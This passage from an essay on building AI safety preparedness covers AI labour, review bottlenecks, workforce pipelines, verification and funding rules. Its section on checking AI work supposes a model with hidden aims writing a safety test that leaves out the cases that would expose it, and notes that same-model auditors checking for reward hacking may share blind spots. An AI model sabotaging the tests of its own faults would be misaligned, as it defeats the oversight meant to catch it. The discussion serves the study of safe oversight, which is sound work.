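Suppose training costs $200,000 and V is $1 million. If p is 90% and R is zero, the training is worth only $100,000 and the funder should not pay for it. If R is instead $300,000, the training is worth $370,000 and the funder should go ahead. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection depends on how soon AI becomes very capable and also on what people can still contribute once it does.

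### What AI changes in each part

The six parts of preparedness capacity combine labour with other things in different proportions. The table gives a rough judgement of how far AI at about the present level, or somewhat better, could replace what is missing in each part.

| Part | What AI labour can replace | What becomes more valuable | What AI labour cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Coding and running specified experiments | Choosing questions and spotting false results | A person who answers for the conclusion |
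| Working organisations | Routine analysis and administration | Procedures for dividing and checking AI work | The legal standing to sign contracts and accept liability |
| Research tools and infrastructure | Much of the programming and repair | Computing power, secure environments and tests with reliable answers | Permission to use an unreleased model |
| Professional networks | Searches for people with relevant experience | Contacts who know what nobody has published | A colleague's willingness to confide |
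| Trust between institutions | Reading and summarising confidential records | A record of accurate reports | Independence and the authority to demand evidence |
| Codified knowledge | First drafts, searches and updates | Recorded decisions with their reasons | Know-how that has left no trace |

Research tools gain the most from AI labour. Coding agents could repair broken tests much faster than a small maintenance team, and could build many versions of a test after a person had designed the first. This would help evaluators keep up as models become too capable for old tests. But an automated repair can change what a test measures, so someone needs to check the repaired test by rerunning it on a model with a known score.

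An organisation could also start with fewer employees. Three experienced evaluators with good agents might do work that once took a team of fifteen, and would have far fewer people to coordinate. They would still need a registered body that a company could hold to a confidentiality agreement, and one resignation would remove a third of the organisation's experience.

AI may not fully replace professional networks. An agent can read thousands of papers, identify an engineer who has seen a similar fault and write to her, but she may discuss it candidly only with someone she knows.

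AI labour is least able to replace trust between institutions. A model can read a company's records without showing them to outsiders, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for material too sensitive to share. But if Anthropic's own model reads Anthropic's records and finds nothing wrong, outsiders have no independent assessment. An evaluator could instead use a model from a different developer, or one it can run on its own machines, though either might be less capable. However good the model is, only a law can oblige a company to hand over records.

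### Checking the AI's work

AI labour poses a particular problem for safety research, because the systems doing the research may have the faults it is meant to find. A model with hidden aims could write a test for hidden aims that leaves out the cases that would expose the model, and the test would still run and produce a reassuring score. A model with no bad intentions could leave out the same cases by mistake.

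Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly because of an argument by Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, since people with flawed judgement may miss the errors. A benchmark reduces the need for human judgement, but someone still has to decide whether it measures the right thing. Scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people can't easily judge, has no comparable score.

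AI systems already check one another. In TasteVal, an auditor running on Claude Opus 5.5 examined every attempt for reward hacking, and people reviewed the submissions it flagged. It flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or the other leading models. The conclusion that Opus 5.5 did not cheat therefore rests largely on the judgement of another copy of Opus 5.5, and copies of the same model are likely to miss the same things.

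Human checking limits how much AI can speed up the work. If people have to do a share h of the original work and AI does the rest m times as fast, the whole job speeds up by

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

If checking takes a fifth of the original effort and AI does everything else ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. Going beyond that would require more reviewers or quicker reviews. This is the main reason to think that R in the training example is well above zero.

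Software companies already face this constraint. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in industries including banking, defence and aviation for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026). One described AI as "a genius junior engineer" whose work needs constant validation. The paper also cites research showing that AI can generate code faster than people can review it.

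Reviewers can save time by checking a random sample. Suppose agents produce 1,000 results, 5% of them flawed, and reviewers recheck 60. If they recognise every flaw they see, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they recognise only half, the chance falls to 78%. For flaws that no reviewer can recognise, the chance is zero, however large the sample. A team can estimate what share of flaws its reviewers recognise by planting known errors among the results. It should do this before an emergency, while there is time to train people who miss too many.

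### What can't wait for better AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that people can't solve alignment first and leave every other problem to the aligned AI, as some hope to, though it accepts that superintelligent AI could solve some of the problems that rapid progress would create. Some problems will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and others have solutions that work only if people start early. For example, governments might agree in advance to share power after advanced AI arrives, while none of them knows which will come out ahead. A government that already had the lead would have less reason to sign.

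MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that AI will speed up some processes much more than others. They imagine the past century's technological changes happening at the same pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have far less time to think about equally important decisions. Institutions can be slower still. In the United States, a key meeting on emergency approval of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason is a rule requiring regulators to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

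Several forms of preparedness take time to build even with AI's help. AI can draft an audit law in minutes, but a legislature still has to debate and pass it. AI can help fill in the forms for a security clearance, but it can't shorten the years of residence that a clearance may require.

Early preparation can also make AI labour more useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend removing bureaucratic obstacles that would stop governments from using advanced AI tools. A safety agency could approve a model for confidential work now, set up secure machines to run it, and let staff practise using it on old cases. Without these steps, the agency might have enough money to run a thousand AI researchers in an emergency but lack permission to show them confidential evidence.

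Some preparation could still wait. A large programme to teach routine coding for safety experiments looks much less worthwhile than it did in 2023, and a funder who expects AI to improve could reasonably postpone research that needs only more hours of well-specified work. Alignment research is harder to postpone, because people would need some way to tell whether the AI doing it was aligned before they could rely on its answers.

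### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

Juniors have learned judgement while doing the routine work that AI can now take over. Each employer has a good reason to use an agent instead of a junior. The agent saves money immediately, while a junior may take years to become an expert and could then leave for a competitor. If every employer makes the same choice, the field runs short of people who can supervise the agents.

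*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) calls the early stage of this process "capability masking". Managers see plausible output from AI, conclude that it has replaced the underlying skill and stop hiring. The loss becomes visible later, when something breaks and too few people understand the system. Rohde cites a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI but believed it had made them faster. That result is out of date as a measure of AI's effect on speed, but it still shows that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. The paper offers a theory drawn from other people's research, mostly on software, and does not measure how much skill any profession has lost.

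There are signs of concern in practice. In *AI and Challenges in Workforce Development*, Venables (2026), who writes about cybersecurity, describes organisations changing from pyramids with many entry-level staff into diamonds with a proportionally larger middle. Bosch and colleagues include the sustainability of workforce skills among the eight dimensions on which they think companies should assess their use of AI.

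The earlier model of mentors shows how a cut in recruitment would affect their number over time. With three years of training and a yearly intake equal to 20% of existing mentors, their number grew by 6.5% a year. If employers halve the intake to 10%, growth eventually stops. If they cut it to 5%, the number of mentors eventually shrinks by about 4.3% a year. The cut would not show in the number of mentors for the first three years, because people already in training would continue to qualify.

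Keeping every junior post would avoid this but would be expensive, and AI may make some of the old apprenticeship unnecessary. Venables wants organisations to help newcomers develop judgement without years of low-level work, and to build AI tools that coach people as well as automate tasks. An evaluation team could give a trainee twenty disputed test runs, have her decide each one before seeing the AI's verdict, and then have her discuss the differences with a senior colleague. In a week she would see more difficult cases than months of routine work might have brought her. The senior colleague would have to set aside a few hours for this, even in weeks when the agents could have done the trainee's work.

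## How the parts depend on one another, and which to build first

The six parts of preparedness capacity are complements to some degree, meaning that having more of one makes the others more useful. For example, a trainee who learns by judging disputed test runs needs a senior colleague's time, a store of old runs and an employer willing to pay for both. How strongly the parts depend on one another affects which one a funder should build first.

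### Two ways to combine six scores

Suppose each part gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means there is enough of it for a particular emergency. Five parts score 1, but trust between institutions scores 0.2 because few companies would let an evaluator in. One way to combine the scores is the geometric mean, which multiplies all six and takes the sixth root:

(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.2)^(1/6) ≈ 0.76

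Under a weakest-part rule, the overall score is the lowest score of any part, 0.2. Depending on the rule, the field is either about three-quarters ready or one-fifth ready.

The rules also differ in what they recommend. Suppose instead that the five stronger parts score 0.8 each.

| | Geometric mean | Weakest part |
|---|---|---|
| Five parts at 0.8, trust at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.2 |
| One strong part rises to 1 | 0.66 | 0.2 |
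| Trust rises to 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.4 |

Even with the geometric mean, the same improvement does about three times as much good when it goes to the weakest part, which here is trust. If all improvements cost the same, a funder should therefore strengthen trust under either rule. But if trust costs five times as much to improve as computing power, the funder should buy computing power under the geometric mean, while under the weakest-part rule that purchase would be useless.

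To find out which rule is closer to the truth, researchers would need cases in which one part changed and the others stayed the same, but nobody seems to have collected any. If an evaluator doubled its computing power without adding staff and produced many more findings, then computing power can partly make up for missing people. If the number of findings stayed the same, something else was the limit.

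Existing examples give mixed support to the rule that the weakest part limits the whole. In the spring, the US agency that defends critical infrastructure could not test Claude Mythos because it lacked access, however good its staff were. Arcadia Impact had about two-thirds of the engineers it needed to maintain its tests, but this slowed its service rather than stopping it. Organisations can work around many shortages in a year but mostly can't in a week, so the weakest-part rule is probably the better guide to an emergency.

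### Leaving work until the money arrives

A crisis could itself supply much of what is missing. The 2026 post *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* uses this possibility to decide which work on verification to do now. Verification means checking that companies and countries keep agreements about AI. One such agreement might be to "pace the frontier", which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define in *How to pace the US frontier* as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to do this deliberately.

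*The scramble* imagines a US president who becomes alarmed about superintelligence and calls the heads of the AI companies to an emergency meeting. Governments took three years to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and two more to bring it into effect. The post expects something closer to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which about fifteen people made the key decisions in thirteen days. Events would then go through four stages:

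- In the scramble, which lasts two to four weeks, the government decides to act and gets a first deal.
- An interim deal buys about three months. It might put strict requirements on the largest data centres, to delay the training of a model that could improve itself without human control.
- A durable deal brings in Congress and other countries, and works more like a treaty.
- Safe superintelligence follows, if people want it and know how to build it.

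The United States could start without China, because China would need 10 to 14 months, by the post's guess, to reach the point where American companies stopped. But the United States could not go far alone.

According to the post, fewer than 100 full-time equivalents now think seriously about monitoring and verifying frontier AI. It would not be surprising, the post says, if that number grew a hundredfold to a thousandfold once an interim deal is in place, with an even steeper rise in senior people. The post compares this to the US response to COVID-19, which provided about $4.6 trillion in federal relief. If the field grew that much, an hour of work done after the crisis begins would be much easier to replace than an hour done before.

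The post concludes that people should now do only the work that someone will need before or during the scramble. Cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model and elaborate controls built into chips can wait, since governments would not trust them on the first day and would rely on spies, satellites and inspectors instead. An inspector could, for example, check by eye whether a data centre has the fast networking that a large training run requires. The urgent work includes inspection protocols, satellite and thermal monitoring, records of where chips have gone, and less technical questions, such as what each country would do if talks failed. The post recommends prizes to attract people from intelligence, arms control and crisis management, a survey of the tools governments already trust, and a memo ready for the president's meeting.

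### Whether the money would find people

Increasing the present 100 people a hundredfold would mean 10,000 people, and a thousandfold 100,000. Whether money could produce that many workers in three months depends on the elasticity of supply, or how strongly the number of workers responds to pay. Suppose each of the 100 costs $300,000 a year, or $30 million in total. With an elasticity of 2, employing 10,000 would require ten times the pay, for a total of $30 billion a year, which a frightened government could afford. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would require 10,000 times the pay, for a total of $30 trillion a year, more than any government could afford. No real labour market follows one elasticity over so wide a range, but the example shows how much the argument depends on people being able to switch to this work quickly.

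A government could find some of the staff it needs by reassigning weapons inspectors, satellite analysts and laboratory scientists. It would not have to outbid their employers, and inspection resembles work they already do. But they would need AI specialists to tell them what to look for. If each of the present 100 specialists directed six newcomers, only 600 newcomers could start under expert guidance.

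Verification experts are especially scarce in China, where they would be needed for a deal that both sides trust. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the verification field as tiny and short of both talent and funding, and reports that mainland China has almost no community working on AI verification for treaties. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures in advance. This would let some of the experts meet before a crisis.

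The post's model for the months after the interim deal is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. That programme showed that money can greatly speed up development, but it could also draw on years of research into coronaviruses and mRNA, and on companies that already knew how to run large trials. Verification has much less prior research and experience to draw on.

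Waiting is also risky for work with a long lead time. If a control built into chips takes three years to design, manufacture and install, work that begins during a three-month deal will finish long after the deal expires. Waiting for the deal before starting makes sense only if governments can keep renewing it. A few people could do the early design work beforehand, since design is cheap compared with manufacturing.

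### The multiplier argument

The expectation of more money can also support the opposite conclusion. If donors and governments will soon have more to spend than they can use well, the best preparation is to produce people and organisations worth funding. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, makes the general case for this in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

Bergal starts from the multiplier argument. Instead of spending a short time on direct work, such as research or evaluation, someone could use that time to persuade an equally talented friend to do direct work for a whole career. Recruiting the friend almost doubles that person's lifetime impact. Bergal notes that this depends on how good the person's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Her evidence that persuasion works comes from Coefficient's 2023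 career survey and individual stories, neither of which has a comparison group.

The time left matters as much as either premise. Suppose an evaluator spends six months recruiting an equally able colleague, who then trains for a year.

| | Work matters for 20 more years | Work matters for 2 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's work lost | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Colleague's work gained | 18.5 years | 0.5 years |
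| Expected gain if only one recruit in ten would not have joined anyway | 1.85 years | 0.05 years |

Recruitment is worthwhile over twenty years even if nine in ten recruits would have come without it. Over two years, it only breaks even if none of the recruits would have come anyway.

Bergal also thinks many of the people now joining the larger safety organisations, including METR, Apollo, Redwood, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams, could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would do more good that way. In 2021, when she divided her time between funding technical research and funding capacity building, she thought the capacity-building work was several times more valuable, perhaps ten times. Opportunities in technical research have improved significantly since then, and she says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

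Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said he didn't know how many of these recruits had the necessary ability, but he thought those who did should strongly consider it. His doubt matters because founders need different skills from researchers. METR also can't hire enough evaluators. If its next ten recruits all left to run courses, its queue of untested models would grow now, though it would have more applicants later.

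### What the critics said

One commenter on LessWrong, a discussion site where the essay also appeared, expected that perhaps half of the people who start working on AI safety in the next year would always be worse at research than AI. The commenter expected the decisive AI systems to arrive in 2028 and would already put less effort into attracting beginners. Someone replied that little of the field's impact comes from research, and that helping people understand the risks matters more. The commenter accepted that their argument applies much less to policy and communications.

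Another asked whether short timelines generally favour direct work. The reply was that they count against programmes for high-school students, but that many other people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. This is plausible for someone who arrives with most of the skills, but less so for research leads, whose judgement takes years to develop.

The most serious objection is that capacity-building also supplies AI companies with people who make AI more capable. One commenter argued that earlier efforts to recruit people concerned about AI risk led, loosely speaking, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, those efforts may have done more harm than good.

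Defenders replied that if the recruitment is to blame for the companies, it also deserves credit for the movement that takes catastrophic risks seriously. They expected that without that movement the world would face the same dangers somewhat later but less prepared. They also argued that a new programme can hardly speed up AI when so much money and talent is already going into it. Their case is stronger for future programmes than for past ones, because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the three companies.

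In the discussion, a commenter from MATS, the fellowship programme, reported that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every job in AI capabilities. At that ratio, MATS does net harm only if one capabilities researcher does more damage than eight safety researchers do good. But this comparison relies on averages, and a single graduate who founds a successful AI company could do more good or harm than hundreds of graduates with ordinary careers.

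Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm by misrepresenting important ideas, putting off people who might have been sympathetic, or giving influence to people who make the field worse. She counts the actions of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder convicted of fraud, as a substantial harm, but believes the overall effect of capacity-building has been very positive. She suggests judging each programme separately. One participant in the discussion proposed asking whether a programme mainly sends people to places that reward building more powerful AI or to places that reward helping others understand it.

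### What direct work adds

Direct work builds capacity too. Juniors need real projects to learn from, and mentors keep their judgement current by doing research. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agrees with Bergal that too few people build capacity, but he stresses that direct work complements capacity building. He wants researchers to spend more time on teaching and recruitment.

Real work also shows what is missing. AISI had to test models to learn how quickly they could beat its hardest cyber range. METR's investigation at OpenAI ran into a processing limit that planning documents would not have shown. A training programme unconnected to such work could spend years preparing people for the wrong job.

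Direct work may also reduce the risk. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, expects superintelligence very soon if nobody slows development, perhaps with a median in early 2028, and advises people to choose work that could produce results in 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommends that most people without a technical background press AI companies or the California government to slow or pause development, and suggests federal lobbying as an option after an incident much worse than the Hugging Face break-in. Technical people outside the companies are advised to measure AI progress and investigate incidents. This plan still depends on capacity built earlier, because somebody must already know how to investigate incidents.

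At the other extreme, *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) gives the example of a local group that takes two years to develop good programmes and two to expand, then runs for five. Its members take five years to become capable researchers and then do five years of research, for a total of nineteen years. Leong concluded that the urgent time for movement building might come long before the urgent time for research. However, nineteen years is the time until the last result, and the earliest members could be capable after about five. In the replies, Thomas Woodside argued that if AGI was five years away, recruiting undergraduates would not matter at all, although outreach to executives, policymakers and established researchers would have a different timetable.

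### A rule for what to start

These disagreements are mostly about how soon the capacity will be needed. A funder can make assumptions about timing explicit with two tests. Let L be a project's lead time, C its cost, d its decay rate and F(t) the chance that the need arrives within t years. Let V be the value of having the capacity when the need arrives, beyond what money could buy at that point. Upkeep costs dC a year.

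The project is worth building if

V × (1 − F(L)) > C + expected upkeep

The left side is Ord's expected value for a slow project.

A project that passes may still be better left until next year. Waiting saves a year of upkeep, but the capacity will be missing if the need arrives in the year between L and L + 1. Let p be the chance that it arrives in that year, given that it has not arrived earlier. Waiting loses V with probability p and saves dC with probability 1 − p, so the funder should start now if

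p > dC / (V + dC)

A low decay rate makes this threshold easy to reach, because capacity that lasts needs little upkeep. Two invented projects show how the tests work.

| | Training research leads | Building a set of cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 4 years | 1 year |
| Cost | $10 million | $2 million |
| Decay rate | 10% a year | 200% a year |
| Yearly upkeep | $1 million | $4 million |
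| Value if ready | $40 million | $15 million |
| Start now if p exceeds | 2.4% | 21% |

The chance of need also has to come from somewhere. These forecasts are invented too.

| Chance that the need arrives within | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short timelines | 40% | 70% | 85% | 92% | 95% |
| Long timelines | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% | 40% |

Under short timelines, the research leads have an 8% chance of being ready, so their expected value is $3.2 million and the funder should not train them. The cyber tests have a 60% chance of being ready and an expected value of $9 million. They would cost $2 million to build and roughly $4 million to maintain. For the tests, p is 50%, so the funder should begin immediately.

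Under long timelines, the order reverses. The leads have an expected value of $30 million, and their p is 20%, far above their 2.4% threshold. For the tests, p is only about 5%, so the funder should wait instead of paying $4 million a year to replace tests that nobody needs yet.

A funder who thinks the two forecasts equally likely should still train the leads. The leads then have a 41.5% chance of being ready in time, which gives an expected value of $16.6 million. Nearly all of that value comes from the long forecast.

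Some projects have benefits even if no spike ever comes. Fist, Khan and colleagues look for such projects in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In the tests above, a funder can subtract the everyday benefit from C. Research leads who do useful research in the meantime are much cheaper to keep ready than a team that only stands by.

The calculation is harder because V for each part depends on the other parts. Cyber tests are of little use if no company will let anyone run them. A funder should therefore first make sure that at least one small team has everything it needs for a real job: evaluators, working tests, a secure environment, a written procedure and an agreement with a company. After that, if there is time, the rule favours parts that are slow to build but last, mainly research leads and records of trustworthy work. If time is short, it favours current tests, better access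 for existing teams, and people from neighbouring professions who can switch within months.

### Timing an exercise

A count of evaluators can't show whether such a team would work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a more direct measure for public health emergencies. It asked state and local health departments to record how long the staff assigned to lead a response took to report for duty, with a target of 60 minutes. A department with a long staff list can miss that target if its phone numbers are out of date.

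Exercises can also expose plans that depend on one another. In October 2016 about 950 people from British government departments, health services and local bodies took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated a severe influenza pandemic over three days. The official report concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were not sufficient for the extreme demands of one. Hospitals planned to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local responders doubted that social care could take them. Counting hospital beds would not have revealed this problem, because the missing capacity was in social care.

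Weaknesses found in an exercise still have to be fixed. The Cygnus report contained 22 detailed lessons, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had dealt with only eight by June 2020. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning. An exercise budget should therefore include money for fixes and a date for repeating the exercise.

AI exercises are newer. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise on an AI security incident with more than 50 AI experts from government and industry. It was the federal government's first such exercise with private companies. CISA used what it learned in a guide to sharing information about these incidents, but it does not appear to have published how long any step took. Because a tabletop exercise is a discussion, it can show who would call whom but can't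 test whether the call would lead to working access the same day.

For AI safety, an organiser could give an evaluator an unfamiliar model without warning and time each step until the evaluator delivers a finding that someone else has checked. The organiser could also plant faults in the model and count how many the evaluator finds, so that speed alone doesn't earn a good result. The times below are invented.

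| Step | Time taken | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing terms with the company | 12 days | A contract signed in advance |
| Getting working access | 3 days | Accounts that staff test every quarter |
| Running the tests | 5 days | More testers or computing power |
| Checking the findings | 2 days | A second reviewer on call |

The whole job takes 22 days. Doubling the number of testers would save two and a half days at most, while signing the contract in advance could save twelve. The organiser could check that estimate by repeating the exercise with only the contract changed, and learn how much the wait for a contract had delayed the other parts.
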